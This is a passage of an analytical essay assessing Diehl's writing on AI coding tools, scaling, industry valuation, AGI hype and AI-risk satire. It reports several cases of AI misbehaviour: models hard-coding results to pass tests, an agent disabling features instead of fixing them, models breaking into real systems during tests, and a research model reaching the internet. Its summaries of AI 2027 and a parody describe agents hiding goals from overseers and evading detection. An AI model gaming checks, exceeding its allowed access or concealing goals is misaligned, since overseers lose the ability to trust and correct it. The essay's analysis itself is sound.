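Diehl also claims that these systems have no world model, or internal picture of what the text is about. Kenneth Li and colleagues had already found evidence against this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A game board is much simpler than the world, but Li's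 model used the same basic architecture that Diehl says cannot support such a picture.

The argument from the definition of knowledge is harder to refute but matters less in practice, because a program can compile whether or not its author understood it. Diehl accepts this and warns against confusing economic usefulness with intelligence.

### Coding assistants in August 2025

*The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem* (12 August 2025) is Diehl's review of AI models as programming tools. Diehl found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could locate a single typo in hundreds of thousands of lines but was liable to get stuck in a loop on a simple find-and-replace. Diehl considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 less brilliant but more dependable, and recommended using them alongside Gemini. The review called OpenAI's GPT-5, released five days earlier, "next to useless" for anything beyond short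 scripts.

Diehl observes that an AI model asked to make a failing test pass may write code that satisfies the test without fixing the software. Suppose a shop's software should add 20% tax, and a test checks that an item priced at 50 comes to 60. The model may add a line that returns 60 whenever the price is 50. The test then passes, but the software still gets every other price wrong.

Diehl also cites "a recent study" that found security flaws in 45% of AI-generated code. This is almost certainly the *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, which the security company Veracode published two weeks earlier. Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 short tasks, but it chose tasks with a well-known insecure solution, such as building a database query out of whatever a user types. The rate across all AI-written code could therefore be quite different.

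Diehl thought bad code would still find buyers, because much commercial software consists of forms, dashboards and code that moves data from one place to another, and companies rewrite it as soon as people start using it. Diehl called this the "subprime software market" and expected models to take over all of it. Experienced engineers would be safe, Diehl thought, if they gave precise instructions and checked the output with strong type systems and other automatic tools. Diehl had recommended more or less the same approach to human programmers in the Haskell years. Diehl also considered fully autonomous software engineers "nowhere near".

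### Scaling and the supposed wall

That forecast depended on Diehl's belief that AI progress was running out. In *What is AI actually worth?* (June 2025), he wrote that scaling, which means improving models by using more data, computing power and parameters, seemed to be reaching its limits. In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst* (July 2025), he wrote that GPT-4's successors felt like minor revisions at many times the cost. By August he was describing the models as "late on the S-curve", where growth flattens.

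Part of this is correct and was never in dispute, since each improvement in a model does take far more computing power than the last. Developers track a model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts loss by about 11%, and the next 11% takes ten times as much again. But people pay for working programs, and a small drop in loss can determine whether a model's code runs.

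The evaluator METR (2026) measures something closer to that in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, shortly before Diehl's essays. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

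Pretraining loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, has also been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's records that it fell about seven times faster after early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The data come from one company and measure how well models predict that company's own code. If they are representative, better methods probably caused much of the speedup. That would fit Diehl's view that size alone would not be enough, but not the June claim that no breakthrough was on the horizon.

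Diehl's own tests also contradict the idea of a wall. For ten years Diehl has rewritten the same small library of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, in one language after another. In *Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?* (February 2026), Diehl tried it with Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. Diehl and the model produced about 900 lines in two half-hour sessions, including a proof that a monad is "a monoid in the category of endofunctors", a standing joke among Haskell programmers. Claude managed short proofs, but Diehl had to guide it through those that needed several steps in the right order. Diehl also had to make the results readable, and one definition went from 22 lines to 7.

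Diehl gave much of the credit to tools that showed the model Lean's error messages as it worked, and said the models had become "exponentially better in the last six months". At the start of that period, in August 2025, Diehl had placed the models late on the S-curve.

This was an informal test with an expert helping. Models did much worse on *LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark of 100 category theory problems. Rongge (2026) announced the benchmark in an online Lean forum and gave the best score as 8.25% on the first attempt and 12% within four attempts. But the need for an expert did not last long either. In September 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Anthropic had put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and "hardly caused a stir", and that nobody needed to write Lean by hand any more.

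The same month, OpenAI took 17 hours to verify in Lean a 166-page proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, assuming 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as long for a page of research. The factor of 20 is a guess, and computing time is not directly comparable to labour, but even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, a person would still have needed 1,328 hours.

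### Doing an engineer's work

Lean immediately checks whether a model's proof is correct. Most software has no equivalent check, and Diehl's account of 2025 is better supported there. In a trial METR ran that year, described by Willison, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

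Coding agents improved within months. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In February 2026 an Anthropic project used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model use cost over $20,000, according to Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). Diehl had written six months earlier that a language model would not be writing secure Linux kernel modules "anytime soon". Writing a compiler is a different task, but few people in 2025 would have called a C compiler subprime software.

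Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner also found that it closely followed existing compilers and hard-coded things to pass tests, according to the summary in Ben's Bites. So a far more capable model still had the habit Diehl complained about. Another example came in October, when Willison quoted a developer whose team had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review. Astra turned off the insecure features instead of repairing them.

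*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. These rates look low beside METR's 27 hours, but METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, while much of a company's work depends on knowledge of its systems and on what colleagues want. An agent that fails at more than half of such research tasks still needs the supervisor Diehl described, though the success rate doubled in seven months, so the current figure is a poor basis for a long forecast.

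Other writers also expect engineers to keep their jobs, for reasons that would hold even if the models improved. In an essay that Willison linked to in June 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't". Laurie Voss, whom Willison quoted in September, accepts that the cost of writing code has collapsed. Voss sees the remaining work as finding out what people want and defining it precisely, which has to be done afresh for every piece of software.

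Diehl has become gloomier. In August 2025 Diehl called models "high-dimensional word calculators" and promised a "quite lucrative career" to engineers who avoided AI and worked in specialised areas, such as the design of niche programming languages. In June 2026 Diehl released a niche language. The post about it, *Prism*, calls it useless except as a kind of art and suggests that functional languages may become economically irrelevant, a hobby for people who love the ideas. Diehl now expects programmers to "babysit these token extruders" while agents automate more and more of the economy.

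### What the industry is worth

Diehl's economic argument begins with the companies buying AI. In the June 2025 essay, he describes executives with no technical background who dream of a firm run by a small elite with hardly any employees, and consultants who sell them plans for getting there. In practice, he argues, the companies build internal chatbots far from their main business because they need to show the board an AI strategy. He cites "recent studies" in which 95% of such projects fail.

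That number probably comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report that made headlines in August 2025. Diehl's site dates the essay to 17 June, so Diehl seems to have revised it later, as with the essay on asbestos. *The GenAI Divide* counted a project as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profit, and relied on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of public announcements. It also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed used their own chatbots for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. These findings fit Diehl's position fairly well, since the tool was spreading while the corporate programmes failed.

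Diehl then values the whole AI industry in the "tens of billions, not trillions", without a supporting calculation. This valuation is hard to defend. In November 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and a profit of $65.3 billion. Two quarters of profit at that level would exceed Diehl's valuation of the entire industry.

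But Nvidia's sales show only that its customers expect a return on what they spend. Dubach puts AI capital spending at $690 billion for 2026, more than double the $300 billion that Diehl called obscene the year before, and says Alphabet's free cash flow is on course to fall by 90%. If companies keep spending at that rate, they will eventually have to collect more than $690 billion a year from users to recover the money, before paying for electricity or staff.

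There is little sign yet of benefits on that scale in the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the evidence for productivity gains in the United States "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised national output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures measure the effect of the spending and exclude whatever the data centres may later produce.

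Diehl overstates the losses in places. In the July essay, he writes that Amazon gets back perhaps twenty cents for every dollar it puts into AI, as though the other eighty were lost. But a data centre earns money for several years, and at twenty cents a year it would return the dollar in five years, before running costs. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *AI inference is obviously profitable* that companies make money when they run a finished model for customers. That can be true even if the companies lose money overall, because they also pay to train the next model.

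Diehl makes a better argument, almost in passing, in the August essay. He expects models to become a commodity, "more akin to a Honda Civic than a nuclear weapon", and thinks some Chinese laboratory will eventually offer one that matches the best of 2025 and runs on an ordinary laptop. If several firms sell nearly equal models, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit goes to users. Investors could then lose heavily even though the technology works. Unlike the claim about scaling, this argument doesn't weaken as models improve, as long as competitors keep up. Diehl's index of AI posts lists nothing on valuations after August.

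### What a crash would leave behind

Diehl would welcome the losses. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the fibre-optic cables and data centres remained, and new owners bought them cheaply. In the July essay, Diehl credits this with making the later internet giants possible, and expects AI's server farms, free models and published research to pass in the same way to smaller companies that solve specific problems for paying customers.

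The history is more complicated, because Amazon dates from 1994 and Google from 1998. Both raised money during the dot-com boom, the kind of boom Diehl wants to see end. Cheap fibre capacity did help later companies such as YouTube. Fibre also keeps its value unusually well, because its owner can send more data through the same cable by installing faster equipment at each end.

Nobody can upgrade an AI chip like that. The rental prices in Diehl's fine-tuning tutorial give an idea of how quickly chips lose value.

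| Nvidia chip | First sold | Rent per hour, November 2024 | Share of the newest chip's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2024 | $3.99–4.29 | 100% |
| H100 SXM | 2022 | $2.79–3.29 | 73% |
| A100, 80 GB | 2020 | $1.79 | 43% |
| V100 | 2017 | $0.55 | 13% |

A four-year-old chip earned less than half as much as a new one, but customers still paid for seven-year-old chips. This agrees with another of Goedecke's posts, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. Someone who bought chips cheaply after a crash might therefore use them profitably for a few years. After that, the electricity would cost more than the work was worth, even if the chips had been free. The buildings, power connections and free software would last much longer.

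Small companies also might not get the hardware. A fire sale favors buyers with cash, which could easily be Google or Amazon, since they have income from other businesses. Bruce Schneier, who signed Diehl's 2022 letter on cryptocurrency, has proposed a different buyer, the US government. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue that both companies promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit and then gave in to market pressure.

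Diehl says little about how a crash would affect people outside the industry. The June essay ends with the hope that a crash won't take a chunk of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, down with it. A month later, Diehl described a collapse as "a purification" that would be painful for speculators. But many pension funds invest in the S&P 500, so the losses would also affect people who never chose to invest in AI.

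## Talk of superhuman AI as performance and belief

Diehl's low valuation of the AI industry leaves unexplained why so many people expect more from it. He had offered an explanation nine months earlier, in September 2024. In *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*, he argued that talk of AGI survives, whatever the evidence, because it is useful to the people who take part in it (Diehl, 2024).

### The kayfabe argument

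Kayfabe is the professional wrestling practice of presenting staged events as real. Promoters decide in advance who will win, and wrestlers keep up their feuds in public. Many fans know this and choose to believe anyway. Diehl adds an idea from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who used the word "simulacrum" for a copy that has no original. Baudrillard was interested in cases where a map comes before the land and people rearrange the land to match it. Diehl thinks AGI is such a map. In his view, researchers describe their work in terms that fit the story, investors fund whatever fits, and people judge a new model more by how close it seems to bring AGI than by what it can do.

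Diehl's argument begins with the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* lists several candidates. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a test of $100 billion in profit. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no short definition. A system could easily pass one test and fail another, for instance by making $100 billion in profit from advertising while being unable to do most jobs. Diehl argues that this vagueness lets speakers change what they are promising and still appear to make steady progress.

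Venture capitalists get deals from the story of superhuman AI, journalists get readers, and researchers get grants. Critics who warn of disaster get a platform and money for safety research. Most of the experts who could expose the story work in the field, so they keep quiet without anybody organising them. If a demonstration fails or a deadline passes, the company calls it learning or "responsible development", and the story continues.

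Diehl assigns the participants roles from wrestling, where the heroes are "faces" and the villains are "heels". The faces are the founders, who always say AGI is eighteen months away. The heels are the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. In wrestling, a frightening villain sells tickets, and Diehl thinks these warnings create the urgency that justifies investing in AI. Politicians and platform executives play the authority figures, who make speeches about regulation but don't change who holds power.

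The usual replies address this position in general rather than Diehl's version of it. The simplest is that a motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Fire insurers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Diehl gained a book and a large audience by campaigning against cryptocurrency, but that isn't evidence that FTX was sound.

A speaker's motives affect how much anyone should rely on their word. Suppose industry leaders had a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it were, and a 60% chance if it weren't. Someone who gave it a 20% chance should move to about 27% after hearing the announcement. If the leaders had a 90% chance of saying it either way, the listener should stay at 20%. The listener shouldn't go below 20% in either case. Diehl has a good reason to ignore the announcements, but whether AGI is near then has to be judged on other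 evidence. Some of that evidence, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete, doesn't depend on a definition of AGI.

### Performers or believers

Diehl begins the 2024 essay by saying that industry leaders who talk about AGI "are not sincere", but later calls the system "less a conscious deception and more a self-reinforcing framework". In 2025 Diehl put more emphasis on belief. That June, Diehl described the movement around the AI laboratories as partly tax avoidance, partly careerism and partly "true believers who genuinely think they are building God in a server farm". In August, Diehl described the laboratories' own leaders, whom Diehl had called insincere in 2024, as having a "millenarian zeal", the fervour of people who expect the world to be transformed soon.

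In the kayfabe essay, Diehl tries to reconcile performance and belief by describing a "spectrum of belief" among the participants, from die-hard fans who take everything literally to insiders who signal that they know it is a performance. This works for a crowd, because different people can believe different things, but it doesn't explain how the same executives can be both believers and performers. It also makes the theory hard to test, since Diehl can count an earnest statement as fandom and a guarded one as performance.

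Diehl had taken a better approach to the investor Peter Thiel, whose worldview combines Christian prophecy about the end times with faith in technology and hostility to liberal democracy. In *Deconstructing the Worldview of Peter Thiel*, Diehl (2023) took Thiel's stated beliefs at face value because that was the simpler explanation, and observed that most people develop ideologies that happen to suit their interests. The same could be true of AI executives, who may believe everything they say, and investors may prefer founders who do. This explanation keeps everything the kayfabe essay gets right about incentives without assuming that anyone is acting.

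Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, also complains that AGI is a vague idea and that its predicted arrival date keeps moving. Heaven's comparison to a conspiracy theory fits better in one respect, because people who spread conspiracy theories often believe them.

Two events in late 2026 count against the idea that the talk is pure performance, since people who were only performing should avoid doing anything that loses them money or allies. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and a new rule that keeps frontier training off the live internet. Such a delay costs a company money and sets it back against its rivals.

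A sceptic can reply that eleven days is short, that any firm takes a system offline after a security failure, and that a model too dangerous to leave running makes good advertising. Diehl had already suggested something like the last point in his remark about delays and "responsible development". The comparison with ordinary security is the strongest reply. The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI took a failure of containment seriously, but weak evidence about whether its leaders expect AGI.

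The other event was a public statement on 18 November, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

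In Diehl's account, the villains are there to make the field look worth investing in. A warning about one company, shortly before it sells shares to the public, seems more likely to put investors off. A sceptic would answer that promoters sell feuds, that signing is easy, and that investors can still take the statement as a sign that Anthropic might be able to build self-improving AI. That may all be true, but if cooperation, silence and open conflict all count as part of the show, no behaviour could count as evidence that it isn't one.

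### Religion and Roko's basilisk

The June 2025 essay contains Diehl's harshest version of the charge that belief in superhuman AI is a religion. Diehl calls the laboratories "monasteries for a new rationalist cult". Rationalists, a community centred on the forum LessWrong, try to reason better by using probability and have worried about AI for longer than most people. Diehl says they have prophets, scripture and a date for the arrival of a "Machine God", and sums this up as "nerd Scientology".

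As a sample of the scripture, Diehl quotes a long passage without naming its source. Its writer imagines a future AI making life "a living hell" for people who gave too little money towards preventing human extinction. Diehl calls such material "the intellectual backbone of the movement".

The passage is from a LessWrong post of 23 July 2010 by a user called Roko. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the paragraph word for word but stops two sentences before Diehl does. Roko argued, roughly, that a benevolent superintelligent AI would save many lives, so each day without it means more deaths. It would therefore want people in the past to have given everything they could towards creating it. People would give more if they foresaw that it would punish those who understood this and held back. So the AI might commit itself to punishing them, or simulated copies of them if they had already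 died.

Other users saw the flaw immediately. By the time the AI exists, potential donors will already have given their money or kept it. Punishing them would use resources and change nothing, so the AI would do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out. Some unusual theories of decision-making allow a threat to work backwards like this, but only if both sides know a lot about how the other reasons, and nobody knows that much about an AI that doesn't exist.

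According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's users broadly rejected the argument. Roko hadn't been asking for donations either, and concluded that nobody should ever build an AI that reasons in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned the subject for years, which convinced many outsiders that the members believed the argument. Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake".

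RationalWiki is more critical. It reports that the idea caused a few people real distress, and argues that LessWrong's leading members accept almost all of the idea's premises while disowning its conclusion. That is a fair criticism of the community's habits of thought, but it doesn't make the post central to the usual case for worrying about AI. That case concerns how companies train models and compete, and it would be the same if Roko had never written anything.

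The wider comparison with religion is more convincing. Forecasts that end in either paradise or extinction resemble older prophecies, and people may believe them for similar reasons. Unlike most prophecies, some of these forecasts include enough numbers and dates to be publicly proved wrong.

### The satires

*Silicon Valley's (totally not a cult) Ideologies* (Diehl, 2024) contains 33 mock definitions, about half of which begin by calling somebody a nerd. Diehl describes effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, as rich people "rationalizing fraud", a reference to donations from FTX. He says that longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the distant future, ignore the billions alive now, and that effective accelerationists are riding an "Extinction express". In his definition, "AI doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone,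 spread fear to get retweets and offer "More AI of course!" as their solution.

That last joke applies to companies that warn about AI while building it, but not to the people who want them to stop. The Center for AI Safety later made much the same complaint in earnest in its statement against Anthropic. Doomers and accelerationists want opposite policies, and mocking both equally doesn't help a reader choose between them. Diehl writes more seriously about the region's politics in *The Rise of Anti-Liberalism in Tech*, regretting that Silicon Valley has turned away from an older hope, borrowed from science fiction, of using technology to free everyone from want and drudgery.

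Diehl's longer satire, *AI Slopocalypse 2027* (2025), parodies a single work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how an invented company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up AI research. Each generation helps to build the next until the agents surpass people at everything. In one ending the company slows down, and in the other it keeps racing and AI wipes out humanity. Diehl follows the racing version almost paragraph by paragraph, replacing research with "slop", or worthless machine-made content.

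| Stage | *AI 2027* | *AI Slopocalypse 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster | AI lets OpenSlop make slop 50% faster |
| What training should produce | A model that obeys instructions, refuses to help with scams or bombs, and doesn't fake its results | A model that is helpful at making addictive content, harmless to quarterly profits, and honest about wanting clicks |
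| January 2027 | Agent-2 could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection | SlopAgent-2 could evade deletion by making itself psychologically indispensable |

The parody's most serious argument is that companies' incentives override their written rules. OpenSlop trains its models to hold people's attention because that makes money. Schools stop teaching, invented articles overwhelm Wikipedia, and officials are too entertained to intervene. By 2028 people are laughing at the safety researchers for predicting a disaster that never came, because "reality just became incredibly stupid, not dramatically explosive". This criticism is plausible for companies that depend on advertising, but it applies less well to a company that charges programmers for code, since its customers notice when the code doesn't work.

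The parody replaces research with slop, which removes the claim that *AI 2027* most depends on, that AI agents will greatly speed up AI research. At one point OpenSlop's agents do the work of 50,000 internet posters at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 1.5 million people, but slop production only quadruples, partly because people have limited attention. Research has other limits, such as the supply of chips, and readers can't learn from the joke how soon those limits would slow it. By late 2026 OpenAI's agents were already doing some of its research unaided, so the premise was no longer easy to dismiss.

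Diehl also keeps the original's account of how people lose control. SlopAgent-4 learns to pursue what its training rewarded, hides this from the people checking it, and designs a successor loyal to itself. In 2030 the final system sedates humanity with a gas derived from cat purrs and keeps everyone alive in pods as a permanent audience. Most people survive, but the ending is still an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, which covers humanity permanently losing control of its future as well as dying out. The parody changes the machine's goal but does not answer the argument about hidden goals.

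The parody also fits poorly with the kayfabe essay, in which Diehl accused AGI's promoters of staying vague so that nobody could catch them out. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave dates and quantities so that people could check them later. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. Diehl mocks this precision by attaching equally exact figures to nonsense. False precision is a real fault in forecasting, but finding it requires examining how the forecasters got their numbers, which Diehl doesn't do in the parody.

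### A Honda Civic or a nuclear weapon

In August 2025, Diehl likened AI models to a Honda Civic rather than a nuclear weapon. The comparison was partly about prices, but also about existential risk. In the same sentence, Diehl called any suggestion that the models were "an existential force" increasingly silly.

This was a reasonable description of the models on sale that month but a poor argument about risk, because a model's price does not show how dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons have not spread widely, partly because the materials are scarce and governments guard them. If the laptop model Diehl predicted could do serious harm, its low price would increase the danger, because nobody could recall every copy. The comparison also depends on the tool doing only what its owner directs, as a car does.

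Events in 2026 undermined that assumption. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic classed this behaviour as misaligned, meaning that it was not what the developers intended.

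These incidents show that a commercially built model can harm uninvolved people without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. The tests called for hacking, so the models were doing the kind of task they had been assigned, but in the wrong place, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. To end humanity or take permanent control of it, an AI system would need a way to kill or subdue people on a vast scale and to stop everyone else from intervening. Breaking into a company's network demonstrates neither ability, although a system that had both would probably need to be good at hacking too.
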